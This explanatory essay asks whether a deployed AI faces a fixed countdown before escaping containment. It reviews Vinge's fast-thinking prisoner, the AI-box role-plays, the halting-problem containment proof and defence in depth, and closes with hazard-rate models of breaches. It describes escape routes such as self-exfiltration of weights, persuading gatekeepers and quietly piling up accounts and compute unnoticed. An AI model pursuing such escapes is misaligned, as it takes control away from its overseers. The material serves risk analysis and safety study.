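# Does a dangerous AI start a countdown? Whether there is a fixed time before a deployed system escapes containment

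## What does the countdown claim say?

The countdown claim is that once a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) exists, or once its developer puts it to use, a roughly fixed time remains before it escapes containment. This adds a time limit to a wider worry, voiced by the computing pioneer Alan Turing as early as 1951, that people may not be able to keep control of machines that outthink them. If the claim is right, each day that a dangerous system runs uses up some of the time left before it escapes. People who reject the claim may think the danger just as great, but they will judge it by other things, such as how capable the system is and how well its operators guard it.

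### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reserves the term for AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. Tim Urban, on his blog Wait But Why (2015), requires only that a machine be at least as able as a human in all areas. Kraus (2025), in the review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid the term in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because people disagree so much about its meaning. They write instead about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. These differences matter because a countdown needs a starting point, and a machine could meet one definition well before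 it meets another.

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that are set by training and determine how the model behaves. Engineers cannot read them line by line as they read ordinary software. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model, so much of the worry about escape is about where the weights could be copied. An agent is a model with tools that let it pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running programs or sending email, as well as by answering questions.

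Containment is the set of measures that limit what an AI system can reach, copy or change. One such measure is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from having any effect outside it. A breach is an action by an AI system that has an effect outside the limits its operators set. An escape is a breach after which the system keeps running where its developers cannot readily stop it. For example, if an agent under test posts a message on a real website against its operators' rules, that is a breach, but it is not an escape if the engineers can still shut the agent off with one command. People worry most about escape through self-exfiltration, in which an AI copies its own weights to computers where its developers did not intend them to be.

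Loss of control is a broader idea than escape. It means that people cannot direct or stop an AI system and have no clear way to regain control. In principle, this could happen without an escape, while the system is still running in its owners' data centre. Usage of "escape" also varies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in Urban's account, uses the word for the moment a machine first gets an internet connection, even if its engineers granted it.

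### What its best-known advocates have written

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closest to stating the claim. In a 2023 interview for the magazine article *Despite Doomsday Warnings*, he said that "boxing", the practice of sealing an AI off from the world, "may buy you a little bit of time", but that the system "will leak out". He is certain that it will escape but vague about how long that would take. He also said that by the time researchers realise AGI exists, it is already too late to stop it, which is hard to reconcile with the short delay he says boxing may provide.

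His academic writing is more careful. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) describes methods that restrict what an AI can do as "at best temporary safety measures", but gives no length of time. Two choices limit what the paper can show about a countdown. Yampolskiy analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, on the grounds that anyone who solved that case could handle the easier ones. He also requires complete safety, because he thinks partial safety counts for nothing when humanity's existence is at risk. By that standard, a safeguard that would fail once in ten thousand years is as inadequate as one that would fail next week, so even a sound proof that nobody can fully control advanced AI would not show when control would be lost. The earlier preprint of the argument, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), also allows that losing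 control does not necessarily put humanity's existence at risk.

Urban is blunter about containment. He writes that "once an ASI [artificial superintelligence] exists, any human attempt to contain it is laughable." He illustrates this with a story about Turry, a machine built to practise handwriting, whose engineers connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later every human is dead. Urban does not offer the hour or the month as estimates. He also doesn't start the clock at AGI, because he says explicitly that the tripwire is superintelligence. He quotes Bostrom's comparison of humanity to children playing with a bomb that ticks faintly. This is the most clock-like image in the essay, but in the same passage Bostrom admits that "we have little idea when the detonation will occur".

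Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim about the outcome, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. AI Frontiers' summary of their book (2025) presents this as the "one easy call" available about the future of AI, that people lose control of a superhuman system by default. But Yudkowsky and Soares also write, in a passage quoted by the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, that nobody knows what the point of no return is, "nor when it will come ...". *The Problem*, a 2025 essay by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, also treats the timing as unknown. It compares superintelligence to a suicide bomb that goes off "at an unpredictable time".

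These authors roughly believe that escape will happen "sooner or later", and they expect it sooner if the machine is more capable. None of them defends a fixed window. Popular versions tend to be vague too. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) describes the fear that a superintelligence "could eventually break containment". Precise dates appear mostly on campaign timers.

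### The four premises

A countdown needs more than the belief that AI is dangerous. It needs all of the following:

1. The system starts out contained.
2. Escape is possible, and the system will act in ways that lead to it.
3. The time this takes is roughly fixed, or at least has an upper limit.
4. Nobody can undo an escape.

MIRI grants that developers could make even a badly misaligned superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground with no network connection and no human contact. But it would also be useless, and companies give AI access to the world because they want it to affect the world. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports a seemingly contrary view from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that even a data centre in a vault with no outside connection would not hold such a system. The vault scenario, however, still allows human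 contact, and in the book's view a machine that talks to anyone could manipulate them into giving it a way out. A deployed system therefore starts with several ways to reach the outside world that its operators gave it on purpose, and how long it stays inside its limits will depend partly on how many more they add later.

The premise about escape assumes that an AI would be both able and inclined to escape. MIRI argues for the inclination on the grounds that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it stays switched on. On this view, a capable, goal-directed AI would work around attempts to shut it down much as a chess program works around its opponent's moves, even without a survival instinct. Kraus doubts that training must produce goals that clash with ours. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with natural selection, but natural selection had no engineers who could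 pause the process, run clever tests and make changes.

Soares himself said in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, that the AIs that try to escape in laboratory tests are not close to succeeding. He said this before the breaches of 2026, but his reasoning still matters for the countdown claim because it ties the danger to what a system can do, and a model too weak to escape does not become able to merely by running for a year.

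The timing premise comes in several strengths, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let *T* be the time from deployment to escape.

- Fixed: *T* is close to some known value, say two years.
- Bounded: there is a time *B* such that P(*T* ≤ *B*) is close to 1, so escape will almost certainly have happened by then.
- Eventual: P(*T* < ∞) = 1, so escape is certain to happen at some point, but no particular date follows.

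Yampolskiy's "will leak out" means that escape will happen eventually. His "little bit of time" suggests a time limit but doesn't specify one. Showing that escape will happen by a certain date requires further evidence about how likely it is in each month or year, and whether that likelihood rises or falls.

It is also somewhat unclear when *T* begins. Kraus points out that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return, but don't make clear why they expect it. If capability rises gradually, there may be no single day when a countdown could start.

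The last premise, that an escape is permanent, is what makes the end of the countdown so grave. In Urban's story, Turry uses its hour online to copy the critical parts of its code to outside servers, so unplugging it comes too late. MIRI adds that engineers normally improve a technology by learning from its failures, which they cannot do if one failure kills everyone. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that an escaped system would still have to get past laboratories and companies that could tighten their security, as well as billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI agents, many with reason to stop it. If people could track down and shut off an escaped system, the countdown would end in a serious but recoverable incident.

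A person can accept three of these premises and reject the one about timing. Yudkowsky and Soares hold roughly this position, so refuting the claim of a fixed window would not refute most of their case.

### Four things that people call a clock

Strictly speaking, the countdown claim is about the time between a system's deployment and that same system's escape. None of the advocates above says how long that time is.

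Many of the numbers people cite describe takeoff instead, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Urban reports that Bostrom distinguishes a fast takeoff of minutes, hours or days from a moderate one of months or years and a slow one of decades or centuries, and that he thinks a fast takeoff is most likely. The experts whom Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2013 were less sure. Their median estimates were a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow AGI within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

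MIRI expects a quick transition and cites the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing to beating any human in three days. *The Problem* also states more generally that AI vastly outstrips people at a skill as soon as it can do it at all "or very soon afterwards". A reader on the forum LessWrong objected, listing chess, mathematics, essay writing and coding as counterexamples, and someone replying in the essay's comments conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic".

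Companies and governments often have a third deadline in mind, the time until a rival builds the same system. MIRI observes that cautious projects may halt, but that this does nothing to stop incautious ones. Urban, following Bostrom, writes that in a fast takeoff a lead of a few days could be enough for the first superintelligence to permanently suppress all its competitors. This deadline depends on what other laboratories do, so it can pass while every existing system is still securely contained.

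The minutes on a symbolic clock do not correspond to any actual length of time. In autumn 2024, the creator of the AI Safety Clock wrote in TIME that it stood at 29 minutes to midnight, which represents the point at which uncontrolled AGI could threaten humanity's existence. He bases the reading on how sophisticated AI is, how autonomously it acts and how far it is connected to physical systems. In the same article, he writes that machines might match human intelligence in one year or in ten.

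Arguments go wrong when people apply a number from one of these clocks to another. For example, someone might argue: "Superintelligence could come within two years of AGI. No box can hold a superintelligence. So once a company deploys an AGI, we have two years before it escapes." The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. The two years describe how long it might take someone to develop a far more capable system, which could be a different model at a different company. They don't measure how long the deployed AGI will stay contained. It might get out in a week or run for a decade without getting out, particularly if nobody upgrades it. The argument also treats "could", which in the 2013 survey meant a one-in-ten chance, as a deadline.

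Everyday warnings can cause the same confusion. Michigan Public (2025) reports Soares's warning that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI, by which he means the time left before anyone builds one. The countdown claim would start its countdown at about the point when that period ends. The campaign site DitchAI goes further. It takes a forecast of when a leading project's AI will reach a certain level of hacking skill and displays it on a timer as the time remaining before humans lose any chance of recovering oversight.

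## Why did early writers think confinement could only buy time?

Yampolskiy's view that boxing can delay an AI's escape but never prevent it is at least thirty years old. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made a well-known case for it in a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. Later writers added a role-playing game, a theorem and a fault tree to the debate.

### Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner

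Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He was answering Eric Drexler, who expected superhuman machines but argued that people could confine them, physically or with built-in rules, and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house with only a narrow data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. Over what the prisoner experiences as years, the prisoner could surely devise helpful advice that would set them free once the masters followed it.

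If a mind runs *s* times faster than its keepers, then *n* years of its thinking take *n*/*s* years on their clocks. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at a million-fold speed-up, which Vinge chose as an illustration rather than a forecast, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds and ten years take a little over five minutes. A keeper who needs one minute to read and answer a message gives the mind nearly two years to plan its next message, and a keeper who sleeps for eight hours gives it about 900.

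The speed-up gives the prisoner more time to think, but it doesn't make information arrive any faster. If the keepers type 40 words a minute, the prisoner receives about 21 words in those 32 seconds, which for it is a year of thought. It can work out more from what it already knows, but it can't find out whether the keepers took its advice until they act. Vinge's prisoner can manage with so little because it is a person who has lived outside and knows what people want. A mind that had grown up inside the box would know much less.

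An escape of this kind might need *n* years of thought and *k* exchanges with keepers who take a time *r* over each. The time to escape, *T*, is then roughly

*T* ≈ *n*/*s* + *k* × *r*

As *s* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second does not change. If the prisoner needs ten years of thought and fifty exchanges with keepers who answer once a day, the escape takes five minutes plus fifty days. Almost all of that delay comes from the keepers, who could lengthen it by answering once a week. If no series of messages would persuade them, no value of *k* is large enough and the prisoner stays inside. Vinge's argument gives good reason to think that a fast mind would have enough time to think, but much less basis for estimating how long its escape would take.

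Vinge's argument about the house also assumes that the keepers act on the machine's advice. Keepers who ignored all advice would be safe from this kind of escape, but they would have no reason to keep the machine. Vinge also thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. This second argument doesn't depend on the machine's speed, and it may have held up better than the first because it implies that keepers will loosen the confinement themselves.

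Vinge's comparison also assumes a motive to escape. He told his readers to imagine themselves in the house, and a person under house arrest wants to leave, but a machine might not. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a way out that doesn't require a wish for freedom. In its example, researchers have trained an AGI to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. The AGI would treat flaws in the game's software as part of the game, and its search for a higher score could lead it out of the game and into the computer running it. This still assumes that the AGI has a goal the outside world can help it achieve, but that is a weaker assumption than a desire to escape.

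Vinge gave one estimate measured in time outside the box, and it counts against a countdown. He guessed that a mind that was merely fast "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Three weeks would be about 57,000 years of thought. If he was right, the danger from such a mind would peak early and then disappear, and a box that held for a month would have contained it. Vinge worried more about minds of a different quality, but gave no figure for how long a box would hold one. He reasoned that a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years might still never reach a human insight.

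### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Yudkowsky set out to show that the weak point of any box is the person guarding it. People kept telling him that they could refuse to let an AI out, whatever it said. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat while one of these doubters played the gatekeeper for at least two hours. He promised to pay the gatekeeper if the AI was still in the box at the end, offering Nathan Russell $10 in March and David McFadzean $20 in July. Both sides agreed to reveal only the outcome.

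After the second game, he wrote down rules for future ones. The AI's player may not offer any real-world reward, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI go. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the minimum time is up, but may resist by any means, including flat refusal. The gatekeeper must decide alone, without consulting friends or a committee.

Yudkowsky won both games. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported three more, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, having won three of the five games overall. According to Babcock and colleagues, other players have since replicated the result.

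The games refute the narrow claim that a text conversation can never change the mind of a person who has firmly decided to say no. They show almost nothing about how long confinement would last. The rules set the two-hour minimum, and if a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, they skip the test ahead a week and the conversation continues at once. One evening of play can therefore represent an afternoon or a year. A person played the AI at human speed, so the games did not test Vinge's argument either. The rules also excluded the second opinions and shared decisions that a real laboratory might use to slow things down.

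The sample is also tiny. Three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95%, even if the games were a random selection. They weren't, because Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against advocates of boxing who could not imagine being persuaded. He also suspected that the people who offered him large stakes were merely curious. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" himself.

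### What computability theory rules out

The pessimists gained what looked like a mathematical proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which applied Alan Turing's result that the halting problem is undecidable. Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran it on itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted.

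Alfonseca and colleagues define a function Harm(*R*, *D*), which takes a program *R* and its input *D* and returns "true" if running one on the other will harm humans. They prove that no algorithm can compute it correctly in every case:

1. Suppose that such an algorithm exists, always finishes and is always right.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and build a new program, HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* ever stops, carries out an action that harms people.
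3. Running *T* by itself hurts nobody, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when *T* stops.
4. The algorithm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether *T* stops.
5. Turing showed that no procedure can reveal this for every *T* and *I*, so the algorithm cannot exist.

To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run and could take at least one harmful action. They conclude that what they call the containment problem is "incomputable".

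They define containment as stopping the machine whenever it would do harm and letting it act whenever it would not. A laboratory that never switches its machine on prevents all harm without any algorithm, but it fails this test because it also blocks everything harmless. The 2021 paper starts with a perfect box, in which experts can study the AI before deciding whether to release it, and the question is whether they could ever be sure it is safe. The theorem is about that inspection, on the assumption that the AI can't escape the box.

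The theorem also does not show that harm will happen. No general method can sort all programs into harmful and harmless, but a given program may still be harmless forever. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, confident in practice that nothing terrible will happen. They reasonably doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

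A more basic reason the theorem has no bearing on timing is that it does not apply to questions with a time limit, and every countdown claim has one. The halting problem is undecidable because it places no limit on how long a program may run. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Likewise, whether a program will do harm within its first million steps is decidable in the idealised setting of the proof, where a checker can simulate the program in isolation. Such a simulation would be hopelessly impractical for a real AI that takes in the state of the world, but this is an engineering obstacle that the theorem does not address.

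The final version is also more cautious than the first. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an early preprint of the same paper, called containment impossible in principle. The published abstract limits this claim to "total containment", and the final version adds that approximate methods could at best make the checker's error rate arbitrarily small, but never zero. Alfonseca told Yuan (2021), a reporter for the website Synced, that AGI might never arrive, in which case the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise".

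*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, traces the argument to a 1953 theorem of Henry Gordon Rice. It objects that engineers need to judge only the program in front of them, not every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, for example, is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as part of its thinking, which would remove the assumption that links Rice's theorem to superintelligence. CSER concedes that complex programs may still have unforeseen consequences.

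CSER is right to distinguish between checking all programs and checking one, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular AI is impossible to check. But companies now sell agents that write and run new programs, which makes today's systems closer to what Alfonseca and colleagues assumed than to the design CSER recommended. The weights of these systems are unreadable, so anyone who wants assurance about them has to rely mostly on tests.

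Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because no general procedure can recognise one. If so, a countdown that began with its arrival would have no reliable starting point. But CSER's objection applies here too, because researchers can examine a particular machine and measure what it does.

### The case for imperfect containment

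In 2016, Babcock and colleagues asked whether containment measures are worth having if they might fail. Developers need to test an AGI to learn how capable it is and what it is trying to do, but the tests that would show whether testing is safe may be unsafe themselves. The researchers therefore wanted a container to run the tests in.

Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by how much they burden the developer. A heavy measure, such as allowing the AI to answer only a few multiple-choice questions, makes it very difficult for the AI to persuade anyone but also ruins most of its usefulness. A light one, such as keeping the computer's off switch within reach, adds almost no burden. Existing proposals were mostly heavy, and Babcock and colleagues thought that competing projects would not adopt them. They argued that less burdensome measures could still reduce the risk, but doubted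 that light ones would contain an AGI that had shown it could improve itself.

Their main proposal was defence in depth, with several overlapping layers of protection so that breaking one exposes only the next, and detectors that alert the developers to any escape attempt. If an AI has to get through four layers and each has an even chance of catching it, the chance that it passes all four unnoticed is one in sixteen. This holds only if the layers fail independently, so a flaw common to all of them would invalidate the figure. Detection also means that time can help the keepers as well as the AI. In Vinge's story only the prisoner learns, but keepers who spot a failed attempt can shut the system down, study what happened and close the gap.

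Yampolskiy's name on this paper is a little surprising, given his later insistence on complete safety. The two positions are consistent if containment is meant only to protect a period of testing.

Bostrom's view is similar. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides ways of controlling an AI into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Capability control includes boxing and tripwires, which shut the system down if it crosses a boundary. Shortform's *How to Control AI*, a popular summary, reports that he may consider good motives most important because the other measures are only temporary. According to an article on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he also holds that developers must put controls in place before an AI reaches superintelligence, since afterwards may be too late. On this view,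 containment supplements alignment, which means giving an AI goals that suit human interests, and is useful because alignment takes time.

Confinement can be called temporary because people intend to replace it, which doesn't imply that it will fail by a particular date. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, suggests that boxing and similar methods may "just stall" a superintelligence, because an unconstrained AI will overtake the controlled one as soon as some other developer is less careful. The post also says this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could do useful work or help people reach a more stable situation.

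Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, tried to set out how containment could fail in a form that risk analysts could use. They drew a fault tree, a diagram long used to analyse nuclear power stations, which starts from a disaster and branches down into the combinations of events that could cause it. In their tree, six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe, so a failure of containment is not enough by itself. Someone must also build an AI that can start improving itself, for example, and human attempts to give the AI safe goals must fail.

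The containment branch divides again, into failures to limit the AI's growth, which may be fast or slow, and failures to hold the resulting superintelligence, either because its developers never tried to contain it or because it escaped. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either type of failure occurs, then restate this as needing both. If each had an independent 10% chance, at least one would happen 19% of the time and both 1% of the time. They also define containment more loosely than usual. It fails only when the AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, so an AI that had copied itself to a few rented servers would still count as contained.

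Every entry in the tree is either true or false. Barrett and Baum left probabilities for future work because they considered the quantities too uncertain. Probabilities alone would not yield a countdown. The tree shows which events must combine, but to estimate a date, an analyst would also need to know how often each event happens and how long its effects last.

### From a sealed box to a deployed agent

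All these writers imagined the AI in a box with a few guarded openings. Babcock and colleagues listed preventing internet access as the most obvious job of a container. Companies now sell that access as a feature, and the agents people use in 2026 browse the web, send email and spend money on their users' behalf. Developers still test new models in sealed sandboxes in the laboratory.

A deployed agent's containment consists of permissions, monitoring and security around its weights. Permissions determine which accounts and files the agent may use, how much it may spend and which actions need a person's approval. People or other programs monitor what it does and can halt it. Security around the weights is meant to stop anyone, including the model, from copying them. The consequences of a failure depend on which measure fails. A badly set permission may lead to an unwanted purchase, and poor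 monitoring may leave that purchase undiscovered for weeks. If the weights get out, the result may be the kind of escape that Vinge and Yudkowsky had in mind.

Some of Vinge's assumptions are now easier to grant. A current model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can look up much of the rest, so it is far better informed than a mind raised in confinement. It also has many channels to the outside world. Whether it would have a motive to escape is as uncertain as ever. Running many copies of a model partly reproduces the speed-up he assumed. A million copies, each thinking at human speed, together do a year of thinking every 32 seconds. But each copy has thought for only 32 seconds, and it can build on what the others worked out only if the copies can share notes, which developers can influence.

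Deployed systems also have no close equivalent to the gatekeeper's single decision. A user may give an agent some access at first, then later connect another account or stop checking each purchase. Another user may give the same model almost no access, so one model can have thousands of different sets of limits at once, and the time to a breach may differ for each. Operators can also tighten those limits overnight or relax them when customers complain, and either change alters the chance of a breach.

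## If escape is possible, is it only a matter of time?

Operators can lower the chance of a breach by tightening an agent's limits, but they can seldom bring it to zero. Whether escape is then only a matter of time, as many people conclude, depends on how the small chances add up.

### Apollo's state of vulnerability

The strongest recent version of the argument comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In Apollo's *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) write about loss of control, but their reasoning applies to escape too. They present it as a theoretical argument and estimate no probabilities. It runs roughly as follows:

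1. AI systems will keep getting more capable, including at things that would help them slip out of people's control.
2. Companies and governments will give them more access and more important work, because this pays and because rivals are doing it.
3. Society will therefore reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI has, or could get for itself, everything it needs to cause a loss of control once something triggers one.
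4. The trigger would be a malfunction. It could be misalignment, in which the AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, or a "pure malfunction", an ordinary fault that has nothing to do with goals.
5. Nobody can guarantee that a system will run for its whole service life without either kind of trigger.

Stix and colleagues conclude that unless the chance of a trigger is zero, "every deployment is a roll of the dice". They add that the dice roll again whenever the system's abilities, permissions or surroundings change. The argument applies even if researchers solve alignment completely, because pure malfunctions would remain. As an example, Stix and colleagues cite the language model GPT-3, which explained the word "distribute" when users asked what a rare string of letters meant. Engineers usually learn of such faults only after they happen, so they can't show in advance that none are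 left.

They also concede that, with enough layers of testing, oversight and control, it could be "feasible to maintain a state of suspended LoC [loss of control] over time". They recommend that society try to keep it suspended permanently.

This concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. Stix and colleagues define a suspended loss of control as one that will happen later, so one that stays suspended forever ought to count as a safe outcome. But they count an outcome as safe only if no malfunction ever occurs, which they reasonably consider very unlikely. A system can malfunction without anyone losing control of it if a safeguard catches the fault, and much of engineering relies on this. The chance of a trigger may well stay above zero while the chance that a trigger gets past every safeguard becomes very small.

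### When small chances add up to certainty

Survival analysis is a branch of statistics that actuaries and engineers use to study how long people live and machines last. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance per month, at a given moment, that an event happens if it has not happened already. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic study of rules for slowing AI development, gives an example. If the hazard of a catastrophe is 0.01 a month, it adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of a catastrophe in that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

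More generally, let *H* be the hazard added up over some period. The chance of getting through the period without an escape is

P(no escape) = e^(−*H*)

The exponential appears because a system stays contained for a year only if it stays contained every day. The daily chances of staying contained multiply, and multiplying many numbers slightly below one has the same effect as adding the small daily hazards in the exponent.

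As *H* grows, e^(−*H*) shrinks, but it approaches zero only if *H* grows without limit. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this condition to civilisation as a whole, stating that long-run survival is possible if and only if the total risk over all future time is finite. A hazard can stay above zero forever and still have a finite total, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1.

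The first of three invented systems has a constant 1% chance of escaping each month if it hasn't already escaped. Its chance of escaping is 11% within a year and 70% within ten years, and it is certain to escape eventually.

Suppose another system starts with the same 1% chance of escape a month, but its operators find and fix weaknesses quickly enough to halve the rate each year. The yearly hazards are 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and so on, which add up to 0.24. Although escape remains possible every month, the chance that this system ever escapes is 1 − e^(−0.24), or about 21%, and more than half of that falls in the first year.

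The last system starts out much safer, at 0.1% a month, but its hazard doubles every six months, perhaps because its owners keep giving it more access. After *t* months the total is

*H*(*t*) = 0.001 × (6 / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/6) − 1)

The system has less than a 3% chance of escaping in the first year, but the median time to escape is 38 months. In 90% of cases it escapes between month 17 and month 51.

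A fixed window is a fourth, extreme case, in which the hazard would have to be zero for, say, 38 months and then so high that the system escaped at once.

| Hazard | Escapes within a year | Within ten years | Ever | Range covering the middle 90% of escape times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 1% a month | 11% | 70% | 100% | 5 months to 25 years |
| Falling: 1% a month, halved each year | 11% | 21% | 21% | None, since most such systems never escape |
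| Rising: 0.1% a month, doubling every six months | 3% | Almost 100% | 100% | 17 to 51 months |
| Fixed window of 38 months | 0% | 100% | 100% | Exactly 38 months |

A falling hazard leaves some chance that escape never happens only if it falls fast enough. If the hazard were 12% in the first year, then half, a third and a quarter of that in the next three years, and so on, the cumulative hazard would still grow without limit and escape would be certain. But the growth would be so slow that the median time to escape would be about 180 years. In that case, "it is only a matter of time" would be true but of little use to anyone planning for the next decade.

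In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) worked out how something such as computer data could have a chance of lasting forever. In one example, the owner stores the data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year, adds another drive every year and replaces any that fail. The data are lost only if all the drives fail in the same year, and they have a 29% chance of surviving forever. The same arithmetic would apply to an operator who started with one safeguard that failed in half of all years and added an equally good one each year. Starting with five would raise the chance that they never all fail in the same year to 94%.

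The drives or safeguards must fail independently, like Babcock and colleagues' layers of protection. Eubanks points out that any constant yearly chance of losing everything at once brings the chance of lasting forever back to zero. For an AI system, such an event might be a flaw in software that every safeguard runs on, or a decision to switch them all off. This is probably the strongest argument for Apollo's pessimism, because adding more layers would not make an unknown fault of that kind rarer.

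Deployed systems don't run forever, though. If a developer retires the system with the steady 1% hazard after two years, the total is again 0.24 and the chance of it ever escaping is again 21%. The developer will presumably replace it with another system that has its own hazard, so the risk continues across the series. Apollo's argument is more convincing about the series than about any one system in it, but the countdown claim is about a single system.

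People may also call an escape possible because they don't know whether it can happen. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an even chance that a system cannot escape at all and an even chance that it has a hazard of 1% a month. She can't guarantee that it is safe, but the probability that it ever escapes is only 50%, and ten years without an escape should lower her estimate that it can escape from 50% to about 23%. Stix and colleagues argue that because nobody can prove a system safe in advance, people should assume on precautionary grounds that control will eventually fail. This may be a wise rule for planning, but it doesn't show that the hazard is above zero, let alone that it stays there.

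### How a hazard could come to resemble a countdown

If the hazard is steady, a system that has stayed contained for five years is as likely to escape in the next month as it was in its first, just as a die is no more likely to land on six after a long run without one. Apollo's comparison with dice therefore fits a steady hazard much better than it fits a countdown.

A fast-rising hazard comes closest to a countdown. If it starts low and keeps doubling, nearly all escapes fall within a period about six doubling times long. For example, if the hazard started at 0.1% a month and doubled every month, 90% of escapes would happen between month 5 and month 11. Someone who knew the starting hazard and the doubling time could roughly predict when a system would escape.

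The date is sensitive to both the starting hazard and the doubling time. If the system with the six-month doubling time started at 0.01% a month instead of 0.1%, the median time to escape would be 58 months instead of 38. If it started at 0.1% but its hazard doubled every year, the median would be 64 months. Nobody has measured either number for a real system.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, contains a scenario with a hazard of this shape. It gives a 75% chance of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff and places three quarters of the total hazard in the last three months. A world that reached those three months safely would then have about a 65% chance of catastrophe before they ended. The 75% is an assumption. Gan uses the same figure and takes it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Even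 in this scenario, a quarter of takeoffs end without a catastrophe. The hazard also rises mainly because developers keep building more capable models, so a model that its owner left unchanged would not follow the same curve. (Gan separates the hazard of operating a model from that of advancing to a stronger one.)

A system that never changed could still have a rising hazard if its escape took many steps and it kept its progress between attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that must pass *k* milestones to complete a dangerous task. Suppose it passes each with a small probability *p* and makes *B* attempts. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is roughly *Bp*^*k*. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the chance is roughly (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*!. With four milestones, doubling the number of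 attempts doubles the chance for an agent that has to start again, but multiplies it by sixteen for one that keeps its progress.

With enough steps, this would closely resemble a countdown. Suppose an escape takes a hundred steps, each of which takes a week on average and can't be undone. The total would average 100 weeks, and nine times out of ten it would fall between 84 and 117. An AI that quietly accumulated money, accounts and computing power might come close to this, and Stix and colleagues mention resource accumulation as one way people could lose control gradually, without noticing. But nobody could notice for nearly two years, and routine events such as closing old accounts, changing passwords and replacing the model could never destroy the progress. If operators regularly erased whatever an agent had built up outside its task, the timing of an escape would become random again.

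### Counting attempts instead of months

A model stored on a disk for a month has no opportunity to escape, while a busy agent can take thousands of actions in an hour. This makes the month a questionable unit. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, counts attempts instead. In this model, an agent works on a task and each attempt ends in one of four ways:

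- The agent completes the task within its limits, with probability *s*.
- It stops safely, by reporting that the task can't be done or by handing it to a person, with probability *g*.
- It does something that has an effect outside its approved limits, with probability *e*.
- None of these happens, and it goes on to another attempt.

Bouke calls the third ending "scope escape", but it is a breach and not necessarily an escape. The hazards compete because whichever of the first three endings happens soonest rules out the others.

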